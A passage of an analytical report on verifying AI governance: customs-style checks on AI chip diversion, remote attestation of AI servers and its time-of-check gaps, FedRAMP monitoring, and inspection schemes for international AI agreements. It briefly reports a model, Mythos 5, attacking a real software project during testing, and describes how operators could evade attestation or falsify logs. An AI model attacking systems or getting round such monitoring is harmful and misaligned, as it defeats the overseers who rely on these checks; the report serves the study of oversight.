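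I think the idea behind these programmes is sound, since a company's procedures change more slowly than the contents of its containers. But trusted status deters misconduct only if members expect to lose it when they break the rules. CBP also needs to keep sampling members' cargo. The Canadian Society of Customs Brokers reported that CBP had exempted Tier 2 and Tier 3 members from "stratified compliance exams". If CBP chose shipments for those exams by sampling, as the name suggests, it gave up some of the best evidence on whether its trust was justified.

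### The law on scanning every container abroad

In 2007 Congress tried to replace selective inspection with scanning of every container. The U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* bars any container from entering the United States by sea unless it was scanned at a foreign port before loading, with both imaging and radiation equipment. The deadline was July 2012. Scanning abroad is attractive if the feared cargo is a nuclear bomb, which could explode in an American port before anyone there had scanned it.

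In October 2007, CBP began a trial of scanning every US-bound container at several foreign ports. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2009) reported that no port had done so. Three small ports scanned between 54 and 86 per cent, but together they shipped less than 3 per cent of the containers bound for the United States. Two larger ports never kept their rate above 5 per cent. Containers that arrived by rail or from another ship were hard to get to the scanners, machines broke down and some images were too poor to use. Hong Kong left after about 16 months, and Busan in South Korea allowed scanning in only one of its eight terminals. By 2022, all but one of the ports had gone back to scanning only containers that looked risky.

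The United States also needed the consent of other governments, and many objected. In 2008 the members of the World Customs Organization unanimously warned of unreasonable delays and congested ports, and the European Parliament called for repeal. Some governments said they might demand that the United States scan all its exports in return.

Congress allowed the Secretary of Homeland Security to postpone the deadline by two years at a time, as often as necessary, by certifying that at least two of six conditions exist. These include that the scanners raise too many false alarms and that scanning would significantly slow trade. Successive secretaries postponed the deadline in 2012, 2014 and 2016. In 2014 Jeh Johnson called compliance "highly improbable", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*. Congress had conceded in a 2009 budget document that full scanning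 "would come at an unacceptably high cost", according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*.

The Congressional Budget Office worked out that cost in 2016. CBO's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* compares the law with cheaper alternatives:

| Option | Cost over ten years (2015 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Image about 5% of containers on arrival, as CBP then did | $1.3 billion |
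| Image about 10% on arrival | $1 billion to $2 billion more |
| Image all containers at all 74 US container ports | $4 billion to $8 billion more |
| Scan all containers at the 121 busiest foreign ports | $12 billion to $22 billion |
| Scan all containers at all 453 foreign ports | $22 billion to $32 billion |

Scanning abroad would cost $80 to $220 per container. CBO's totals imply that CBP's existing practice costs roughly $190 per container imaged, though CBO does not state that figure. Since each scan would have cost about the same as before, the law's expense came mainly from the number of containers.

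CBO's summary lists delay as one of three main obstacles but doesn't estimate it, and the government doesn't publish how often it holds shipments. Szakonyi (2026), in *Hold up*, describes one case from the Journal of Commerce's reporting. Federal agents took 17 days to inspect a glass importer's container, which also held up nine others on the same shipping document. The importer is disputing a bill of nearly $45,000 for storage and other fees. This case is probably extreme, but it shows that the scan can be a small part of an inspection's cost.

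Checking almost everything is possible in some places. CBP scans about 98 per cent of the rail cars that enter the country, probably because trains cross the border at a few fixed points on American soil. CBP's Diane Sabatino told Congress in *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* (2026) that the agency also planned to scan 70 per cent of commercial vehicles at the south-western land border by the end of September 2026. Vehicles drive through the new scanners while officers elsewhere read the images. But of the 150 large fixed scanners that CBP bought with 2019 funds, only 50 were installed and 43 were still in storage at the end of 2024.

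### Chips after the border

Several existing and proposed measures for AI chips resemble these customs tools. BIS, the export-control bureau, already picks risky shipments for its end-use checks. Avellar's accredited auditors and the inventories that the Chip Security Act would allow resemble the customs audit, as does the comparison of Megaspeed's imports with its stock of processors. BIS's counterpart to the trusted-trader programmes is its "validated end user" scheme, which it opened to data centres in 2024. The scheme allowed approved operators to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, in return for reporting and on-site reviews.

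Random selection may be the most useful customs practice for BIS to copy. If BIS visits only suspicious buyers, it can't learn how much smuggling its criteria miss. Even a modest random sample of buyers would put Epoch AI's estimate of undiscovered smuggling on a better basis, provided inspectors could get in and recognise substitutes.

Seals transfer less well to the oversight of AI chips. A seal on a crate could show that nobody had opened it between the factory and the data centre, but the customer has to break the seal to install the chips.

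A more serious problem with the comparison is that AI chips can be diverted long after they cross the border. The border is the last good place to find drugs hidden among furniture, and CBP has no reason to track legitimate furniture once it has cleared customs. But an AI chip may leave the United States or Taiwan legally and be diverted two years later, when it is still valuable and easy to move by van. If 5 per cent of the chips in a region were diverted each year, almost a fifth would be gone after four years, even though every chip had passed its border check.

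Trusted status is also a weaker incentive for a shell company set up to divert chips than for a furniture importer that ships every week, because only the importer has years of faster processing to lose.

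## Software attestation: evidence that the approved system is still running

A seal on a crate of chips is no use once the customer has opened it, but remote attestation can provide evidence after the machine is installed. The machine sends a signed statement of its hardware and the software it loaded, which someone elsewhere checks before trusting it. A bank, for example, can refuse to deal with a computer that fails the check. An overseer of AI could use the same method to find out, without a visit, whether a data centre is running the model that testers examined.

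### Hashes, signatures and a root of trust

Attestation relies on two standard cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Identical files always have the same hash, while a change anywhere in a file gives a completely different one, and nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash. An AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can fill hundreds of gigabytes, but an inspector needs only about 64 characters to recognise an exact copy later. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) suggested using hashes to extend an inspection of a military system such as a drone. Inspectors would examine the code once, record its hash and compare hashes from then on.

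The sender of a message creates a digital signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

A program can't be relied on to calculate its own hash, because a modified program could report the approved one. The hashing has to start from something the machine's owner can't change, called a root of trust. This is typically a small program that the manufacturer fixes in the chip, along with a private key that never leaves the chip. When the machine starts, this program hashes the next program, records the result and only then runs that program. The second program does the same for the third, and so on up to the operating system and the application. Every program after the first therefore has its hash on record before it can interfere with anything. Nothing hashes the first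 program, so everyone has to accept the manufacturer's assurance that it is sound.

### One exchange, step by step

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published it as guidance rather than as a binding standard. In one example, a manufacturer ships devices containing an encrypted AI model and wants to unlock the model only on devices that nobody has tampered with. The device is the attester, which produces the evidence. The verifier judges that evidence, and the server that holds the decryption key is the relying party, which acts on the verifier's judgement.

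1. The device asks the relying party for the key.
2. The verifier generates a nonce, an unpredictable number for this exchange only, and the relying party passes it to the device.
3. Protected hardware in the device takes the hashes recorded at start-up, adds the nonce and signs the whole statement.
4. The device sends the statement to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier.
5. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a key the manufacturer has vouched for, that the nonce is the right one, and that the hashes match a list of approved values.
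6. The verifier returns a verdict with an expiry time, and the relying party releases the key or refuses.

The nonce proves that the answer is fresh, because an answer saved earlier can't contain a number that the verifier has just generated. Without the nonce, *Remote Attestation* (2021) explains, an attacker could save a good answer from before the device was compromised and send it again afterwards.

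Birkholz and colleagues also describe a "passport" arrangement, in which the device keeps the verdict and shows it to many relying parties. This saves work, but the verdict gets older, so each relying party sets a maximum age. If the limit is ten minutes and the verifier issued its verdict at 12:00, a request at 12:11 needs a new check. Designers of attestation systems must therefore decide how long a result stays valid, which people who rely on a security certificate often never consider.

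### A fresh signature on an old measurement

The nonce shows that the device signed its answer recently, but the measurements in the answer may be much older. Suppose a server starts on Monday and its hardware records the hash of the approved program. On Wednesday an intruder exploits a flaw and alters the program in memory. On Friday the verifier sends a new nonce and receives a correctly signed answer containing Monday's hash.

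Software can change between the time it is checked and the time it is used, a problem computer scientists call the gap between time of check and time of use. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) notes that ordinary attestation provides no information about a device's software before a check or between checks. Birkholz and colleagues add that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, so a verifier can only limit the age of the evidence it accepts.

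The gap also exists in AI hardware. Intel processors and Nvidia's AI chips (GPUs) can together create a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the owner's operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Isolation makes it harder to tamper with that software later, but if somebody does so through a flaw in the approved program, the launch measurement will still look correct.

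### Narrowing the gap

The simplest remedy is to attest more often. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for protected AI computing, reports that a complete check of a processor and an Nvidia H200 GPU takes about 1.2 seconds. An hourly check would take up about 0.03 per cent of the machine's time, even if the machine could do nothing else during the check.

But repeating the attestation helps only if the machine measures its software again. If it only signs Monday's hash every hour, the verifier can tell that nobody has restarted it with different software, but not whether anything in memory has changed. A forced restart produces a new measurement but interrupts the work, and an intruder who finishes before the next restart can still escape detection.

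Run-time measurement records changes as they happen. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) analyses RATA, a design for small devices. Whenever anything modifies the program memory, the hardware writes the time into a protected area that software can read but not change. The device includes this time in every signed answer to the verifier. If the last approved update was on 1 March and the answer gives 9 March, somebody changed the program without approval, even if they have since restored the original. The paper includes a proof that an intruder could hide the change only by forging the recorded time, which the hardware and cryptography should prevent. A second version needs no clock in the device because it links changes to the verifier's challenges. Checks are also faster because the device usually does not have to hash its whole program memory.

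RATA records changes to a program much as an electronic seal records each opening of a nuclear container, so the verifier gets continuity of knowledge rather than a series of snapshots. However, RATA protects program memory on simple devices, and an AI server is far more complicated. The server's behaviour also depends on weights, instructions and connected tools, which can change while the program stays the same.

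An operator could have one version of its software approved and then serve a modified version, also correctly signed, to certain customers. To prevent this, the operator publishes the hash of every version in a public log that nobody can edit undetected, and customers' devices reject any server whose attested hash isn't listed. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests from phones and computers, around such a log.

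A log makes secret versions hard to use, but a harmful version can appear in it openly if nobody examines the entries. The log also depends on attestation to connect an entry with a running machine. Logs and run-time measurement therefore complement each other, and the verifier collects the results through repeated attestation.

### How the US government monitors cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services that American agencies use. It once called its follow-up checks "continuous monitoring". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) recounts that FedRAMP later criticised that system for requiring little more than periodic vulnerability scans.

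In its place, FedRAMP requires several kinds of evidence at different intervals. An outside assessor examines most certified services at least once a year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to look at the actual security measures, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just review documents or screenshots. Every three months, the provider reports changes, accepted vulnerabilities and incidents to its government customers.

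FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) also requires providers in the middle security class under the newer certification route to include daily measurements for up to the past year, where they exist. A customer can then see whether a protection worked in June as well as on the day of the audit.

Automated checks ran even more often than the reports during the pilot phase. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to check computer systems at least every seven days, or every three days at a stricter level, and everything else at least every three months. Assessors could rely on a screenshot as evidence only when judging the process that produced it. It is easier to tidy up a system for a screenshot than to tidy up a process that has produced data for months.

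FedRAMP (2026) reported 14 qualifying submissions to the pilot's second phase and listed among its impressions "No more racing to complete paperwork just before an audit". That would reduce staging if it lasts. But this is the programme's own informal assessment of a few volunteers, and it does not show whether the new checks found more security failures. Most existing providers do not have to adopt the rules until 2027, so better evidence will take time.

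FedRAMP's rule on material changes is unusually precise. A provider may make routine recurring changes without telling anyone. It must report an "adaptive" change, which adds no substantial risk that needs close assessment, within 10 business days of finishing it. It must give notice of a "transformative" change, which is likely to alter earlier judgements of risk, 30 business days in advance, send final plans 10 business days in advance, and report again after completing the change and after checking the result.

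Customers can use these deadlines to judge when to reconsider an old assessment, but the provider decides which category a change belongs to. Kwon and Casper found the same weakness in AI laws. A provider that replaced an AI model would save about six weeks by calling the change adaptive.

Most of the daily evidence also comes from software that the provider runs. An honest provider benefits from finding faults early, but a dishonest one could alter the figures before anyone else sees them. Attestation could make that harder by proving that an approved program produced the figures. The yearly assessment would still have to establish that the program measured the right things, as Brown argued about the baseline for continuous auditing.

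### What attestation could prove about AI

With suitable hardware, an attested AI server could prove which chip it has, which code it loaded and which weights that code is using. The signing key identifies the chip. Ping-based location verification also relies on replies signed this way. The start-up measurements identify the code. The approved code would then hash the weights file while loading it and include the hash in the signed statement.

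A customer could then check which model had answered a particular request. For example, the approved program could create a new key inside the protected environment and attest to that key together with the hash of the weights. It would sign every answer with the key, and the customer's software would check the signature. The developer would not have to reveal the weights, since nobody can work them out from the hash.

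Two attested hashes would have shown Facchini whether GPT-4.1 still had the same weights a year after the first audit. A matching hash is strong evidence that the weights are the same, but a different hash doesn't show how much they have changed. Providers often compress a model's weights to make it faster, and the compressed model may behave almost exactly like the original yet have a completely different hash. An overseer would have to approve each compressed version separately or accept the developer's word that it was equivalent. Testing each version is more work, but it avoids assuming that compression is harmless.

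Attestation also cannot prove that an approved model behaves well. If UK AISI's servers had attested to their software in July 2026, the attestation would have confirmed that Mythos 5 was running while it attacked a real software project. Attestation can show that the tested software is still running, but any problem the test missed will still be there. A filter or tool that attestation doesn't measure could also change without affecting the attestation result.

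An attested program may also have many uses. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that even trusted hardware often gives little detail about how a GPU is being used. General software for training models, for instance, has the same hash whether it trains a small model or a forbidden large one. To tell the two apart, an overseer would need the program itself to record the size of each run.

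Attestation can't reveal a machine that nobody has declared, just as inspections of Iraq's declared nuclear sites could not reveal its secret ones. An overseer could narrow this gap by comparing the keys a chip maker has issued with the keys that appear in attestation reports. But the chip maker's records would not include older chips without such keys, or chips from other makers.

### The cost in computing speed

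Protected AI computing is already for sale, and researchers have measured how much the protection slows it. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same tasks on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs with and without the protection. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) compared two language models on an older Nvidia chip. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites earlier measurements on two sizes of Meta's Llama model.

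| Task | Source | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, well-configured software | Asad and Grunseid | about 1 to 3% |
| Answering requests, unmodified software | Asad and Grunseid | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | Asad and Grunseid | 10 to 13% |
| Answering requests, two models on one H100 | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* | 17.7% and 21.1% less text per second |
| Answering requests, small and large Llama | *Crypto x AI* | under 7% and near zero |

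Protection hardly slows calculation inside the GPU. The delay comes mainly from encrypting data that passes between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, each command to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. The simple test program they built needed about 181 commands for each step of generating text. Protection made the step take 2.41 times as long when the program sent the commands one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded them in advance and sent them as one batch.

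This helps explain why the figures in the table vary so much, though the chips, models and programs also differ. Measurement errors can add to the spread. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs gave 16 per cent for a task whose true overhead was 2 per cent, because a previous test had left the GPU in an abnormal state. Their low figures show what is possible after careful tuning, and their employer, which has an interest in selling protection, would naturally emphasise them. The H100 result is probably a better guide for an operator that simply switches the protection on.

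Less is known about the slowdown in the largest training runs, which may interest governments most. Eight GPUs in one machine ran 10 to 13 per cent slower, entirely because communication between them was encrypted. Large runs use thousands of machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. If the same slowdown held at that scale, a 90-day run would take roughly ten days longer.

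An overseer may not care about keeping the data secret, but the encryption also stops the owner from altering what passes between attested parts. Attestation adds engineering work. Operators have to patch and tune their software, but the hardware restricts the precise timers and profiling tools that engineers normally use, because those tools could leak protected data. Somebody also has to keep the list of approved hashes up to date, or a harmless security update will look like a violation.

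### Who controls the machine and the keys

Researchers have published attacks that break some hardware protections using physical access to the machine, and chip makers have responded that their products are not designed to withstand such attacks. *Crypto x AI* explains that the makers gave up resistance to physical attacks in return for very low overhead. Somebody therefore has to assess separately where the machine is and who can physically access it.

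This is often acceptable for an ordinary cloud customer, who worries about hackers or a curious administrator and trusts a large cloud company to guard its buildings. In AI oversight, the inspected party may own the building and the machine. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may trust devices on its own premises but not similar devices that belong to others, because physical possession makes more attacks possible. An overseer who suspects the owner would therefore want cameras, seals or occasional inspections around the servers. Attestation could still reduce the number of visits, since inspectors would only have to check that nobody had opened the hardware.

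Ordinary attestation fails if the overseer trusts neither the processor nor the GPU, as *Timing and Memory Telemetry* acknowledges. The paper instead uses the GPU's responses to assigned puzzles as rougher evidence. These measurements might reveal heavy use of a chip, but they could not identify a program as precisely as a signed hash.

Attestation also makes everyone depend on the chip maker. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the manufacturing process that installs the keys can forge evidence. A stolen manufacturer's key could cast doubt on every machine that relies on it, while a careless inspector misjudges only one site. A government could also pressure a manufacturer in its territory to vouch for a false device, which would be a serious problem in an agreement between rival states. Using chips from several makers would limit the damage, but the verifier would have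 to understand each maker's system.

If an attestation shows that a device is running an outdated program, attackers who obtain it can learn which known flaws to exploit, so verifiers have to protect the records they collect.

Attestation also makes remote control easier, which gives owners another reason for caution. Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected timer that restarts a device if the timer stops receiving recent proof of the device's good health. They intend it to defend against malicious software that blocks updates. A foreign government that controlled approvals for a similar timer could disable a data centre by withholding them.

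A chip that only signs statements doesn't have this power, but the relying party can create it by making something essential depend on the verdict, as the manufacturer in the earlier example does with its decryption key. Even an honest customer could then lose access to the model if the verifier's servers failed. An overseer that wants only evidence can avoid this by letting a machine keep running after a failed check and sending somebody to investigate. A violation may continue for longer under this arrangement, but a false alarm leads to a visit rather than the loss of a data centre's output.

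## Verifying an international agreement on AI

When a server fails its attestation, an overseer can send an inspector within its own country, but governments must first agree before an inspector can come from abroad. No international agreement on AI yet gives anyone the right to make such an inspection.

### What governments have signed so far

In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland, leaders or ministers from 18 other countries, and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Neither the United States nor China is among the signatories listed in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

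The US and Chinese governments have mostly dealt with each other. After a summit in Washington the same month, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made by AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An incident channel lets each government choose what to share and doesn't require it to prove anything.

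The signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November named verification as an area that urgently needs results, according to the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers promised to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. An inspector could test a shutdown mechanism in an afternoon, but the signatories left oversight to national authorities and created no international inspectorate. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The Dutch text lists nine governments and nine companies, while President Macron counted 18 national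 leaders and 11 AI leaders two weeks later.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, including independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He wanted the framework ready within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the framework (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

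### Which promises anyone could check

Researchers have gone into far more detail than diplomats. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes difficult conditions. A method that works under them should also work under easier ones. The report assumes that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may soon get much more out of the same chips. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover.

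They then judged how well states could verify different kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | If implemented today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
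| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These are expert judgements, not test results. Nobody can yet verify the agreements that would restrain a country most, and the understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI is closest to the bottom row.

### A limit on chips

If states agree on how many advanced AI chips each may hold, inspectors can learn a good deal from a single visit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, describes in its *Summary* (2026) how inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, examine them for tampering and audit the site's security. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds visits to chip factories, where inspectors could establish how much each plant produces.

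A count of a state's chips goes out of date with the next delivery, so the verifier has to keep accounts between visits. If a state starts with a million chips, receives 300,000 and scraps 50,000 under supervision, the next inventory should find 1.25 million. A shortfall would mean that chips had gone somewhere else, and a surplus would mean that the state had an undeclared source.

Neither the visit nor the accounts would reveal a data centre that was secret from the start. Wasil and colleagues list five methods for finding one that need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They consider infrared images particularly promising because computing hardware gives off heat that is hard to mask. Each method has known countermeasures, and energy data may reveal only large violations.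 The methods are therefore more useful for deciding where to inspect than for proving a violation.

MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, since many data centres don't train AI and the chip supply chain has few channels to monitor. Negotiators would still have to define which chips the agreement covers. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Exempting consumer processors would make an agreement much easier to run but leave a good deal of AI work outside it.

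### A limit on large training runs

A promise not to train very large models is harder to check by visiting, because a training run can start and finish between visits. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the largest runs of 2024 used about 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, such a run takes 29 days on 10,000 chips and about three days on 100,000. An inspector who visited on four random days a year would have a 28 per cent chance of arriving during the longer run and a 3 per cent chance during the shorter one. Even an inspector who arrived during a run would see only that the machines were busy.

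Inspectors can establish on a visit whether a large training run is possible. Large-scale training requires chips to exchange data very quickly, so inspectors could check that the links between them are too slow for it. They would need assurance that nobody upgraded the links afterwards. MIRI would like chips that can run finished models but cannot train new ones. The findings from a visit would then last, because an owner can't easily redesign a chip. Existing chips specialised for running models don't meet this standard, since a determined state might still manage to train on them.

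At sites that can train large models, verifiers need evidence covering the whole period between inspections. MIRI suggests that data centres log what their chips do and that verifiers rerun part of the logged work on hardware both sides trust. It also suggests that verifiers monitor power use and network traffic for patterns that indicate a large training run.

Harack and colleagues combine logging and rerunning in a way that protects secrets:

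1. While the data centre works, it produces hashes of the code, data and model weights it is using, and the verifier receives only the hashes.
2. The operator later supplies the actual files to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes and test whether the work complied with the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

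As with mailbox declarations, the operator commits itself in advance. If 2 per cent of the logged jobs were falsely described, a verifier that checked 200 jobs at random would have a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one false description, provided the log was complete.

The hashes can come from the protected mode that some AI chips already have, or from separate devices that record all traffic on the data centre's network. Using both would prevent a flaw in one maker's chips from undermining the whole system. In either case, inspectors must first examine the hardware, and monitoring must continue after they leave.

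Speed matters more for verifying training runs than for verifying chip stocks. Daley considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare all runs above a threshold. He points out that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants attestation during training, a quick challenge procedure, and consequences that the parties agree on in advance, such as tighter inspection or loss of market access.

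### A limit on how models are used

States might also promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as attacking one another's power grids. A visiting team could test a model, read the operator's rules and confirm that a filter was working that day, but it could not establish what the operator asked the model to do after the team left.

Inspectors first need to establish whether the model they tested is the one in use. MIRI suggests checking this with protected hardware, which could expose a state that submitted a weaker model. But it adds that today's chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government, and that evaluators are still struggling to keep up with what models can do.

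Of the three promises, a visit helps least with this one. Verifying the promise itself may require monitoring every running copy. MIRI thinks this might be feasible if the weights stay in a few well-guarded data centres. Once a state has put a model into drones or other mobile equipment, Harack and colleagues see little prospect of detailed verification, both because of technical limits and because militaries are reluctant to let rivals examine their weapons.

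### Can inspectors replace hardware that isn't ready?

The proposals differ most on this point. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher (2024) argues that, given enough political will, physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet feasible. According to MIRI, in-person inspections of data centres could begin almost immediately.

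Harack and colleagues agree that states could set up checks by people comparatively quickly. But they would not base an agreement on these checks alone, because admitting people creates security problems and people can be unreliable. Wasil and colleagues expect that inspections of data centres could detect forbidden training only if the chips keep some kind of activity log.

Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. Scher asks what would be possible if governments badly wanted an agreement, while Harack and colleagues assume that the computers may be doing secret military work, in which case few governments would let a foreign inspector study them closely. The rest of the disagreement depends on what needs checking. Inspectors can count chips and trace cables, so physical access is a good substitute for chips that report their own location. They cannot see what a chip is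 computing by looking at it, so for training runs, access is useful mainly because it lets them install cameras, power meters and network recorders. Once these are installed, Scher's approach is similar to the Oxford one.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose a new organisation with three layers, starting with remote monitoring. The first layer, a Global AI Monitoring Network, would collect data on power grids and semiconductor exports, cloud usage patterns, and readings that operators volunteer. The second is visits, which would take place after an anomaly, at a member's request, or routinely at the most important sites. The third is a right of challenge that certain anomalies in computing data would trigger automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

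Much of this could start without new chips, and the inspections would not go unused, as the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections have. But grid data can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a busy month of serving customers, and a cheating state won't volunteer revealing data. The routine visits therefore matter more than the word "backstop" suggests, because, like random customs checks, they can show what the network is missing. The automatic trigger also needs a threshold, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave its calibration for later. If the trigger is too sensitive, inspectors would keep arriving at compliant data centres, and governments might soon stop admitting them.

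### Where the comparison with arms control is weak

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector who finds sarin has therefore found a violation, but one who finds chips has to judge what they are for. Sarin is an unusually easy case, though. Enriched uranium has a civilian use as fuel for power stations, so nuclear inspectors measure its quantity and enrichment. Limits on chips and training runs work in the same way, because they restrict a quantity whatever its purpose. Limits on how AI is used still require inspectors to judge purpose.

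Mixed use also makes monitoring more revealing. Daley warns that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. He describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears this hands over less data, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the first state grows more afraid. Better analysis can make this worse because it extracts more from the same records, including old ones. He proposes designing each monitoring channel to carry the evidence of compliance and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected state audit what was collected. Researchers have measured and reduced the leakage of extra information in six limited tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

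Rules for AI would also go out of date quickly. The chemical weapons inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations when a treaty was signed would need an eighth of that three years later, and could fall below the treaty's threshold. Some models also gain abilities by reasoning for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Daley proposes treating training computation as a temporary warning sign and revising the rules in short cycles. That seems right, but every revision would reopen the bargaining. He also expects opponents to present each imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement can't be verified, as opponents of a nuclear test ban once did. A limit on chip stocks would go out of date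 more slowly than a limit on training, although better algorithms would also let the same chips do more.

Inspectors would be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, several times the pay of a nuclear or chemical weapons inspector. Governments could afford to match the lower end. Two hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, less than the IAEA spends on safeguards. Many of the jobs, such as counting chips and checking seals, don't require an AI researcher. But higher pay wouldn't quickly increase the number of people who can interpret a training log, and hiring them would take them from companies, national institutes and independent evaluators that also need them.

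The deepest objection is political. Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Some of the treaties that limited long-range nuclear weapons rested partly on each superpower accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. Daley notes that a race for advanced AI might instead give the winner a lasting monopoly. The leader would then have little reason to accept monitoring that warned its rival, however well the monitoring worked.

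A verified treaty doesn't have to rest on parity, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. But its inspectors mostly check states without nuclear weapons, while an AI agreement would have to check the states that are ahead. A more modest bargain may be possible between the leading states. Daley thinks two rivals could both want early warning of each other's large training runs if neither expected a small lead to last and both feared an emergency scramble to catch up. Washington and Beijing's agreement to set up an incident channel is weak evidence that they value warning, but it isn't evidence that either would accept a limit.

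### How long preparation would take, and what it would cost

The published estimates of time vary with the method:

| Method | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| In-person inspection of data centres | Almost immediate | MIRI |
| New devices outside the chip, such as network recorders | Perhaps several months to design, build and deploy | Harack and colleagues |
| New mechanisms inside chips | Several years before they form a meaningful share of AI computing | Harack and colleagues |
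| Verified rules for computation in data centres | A few years | Harack and colleagues |

All of these assume that governments make a serious effort, and the estimate of several months is a best case. Harack and colleagues say the difficulty, cost and time of deploying the network scheme at scale are still unknown. Daley recalls that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to verify a nuclear test ban before negotiators used them. Within Guterres's one-year target, governments might agree on a written framework and a right to visit data centres, but they would be unlikely to have a working system for checking computations.

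No one seems to have published an estimate of what a complete system would cost. Estimates exist only for the cheap parts, such as servers for locating chips and the salaries of inspectors. The neutral data centre, the network recorders and the slowdown from protected computing could cost far more, and the total would depend on how many sites and old chips the agreement covered. Harack and colleagues treat the burden as something to negotiate, since each state must decide how much money, delay and lost computing speed it would accept for a little more certainty.

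States can start some preparation before there is a treaty. Harack and colleagues advise them to track AI chips and the equipment that makes them, and to develop their own tests for models while keeping parts of those tests secret. They also advise against putting AI data centres next to sensitive military equipment. A government can follow that advice cheaply while it is still choosing sites. If it doesn't, it may later have to refuse an inspection it would otherwise have accepted, because the inspectors would see too much of the military equipment on the way in.
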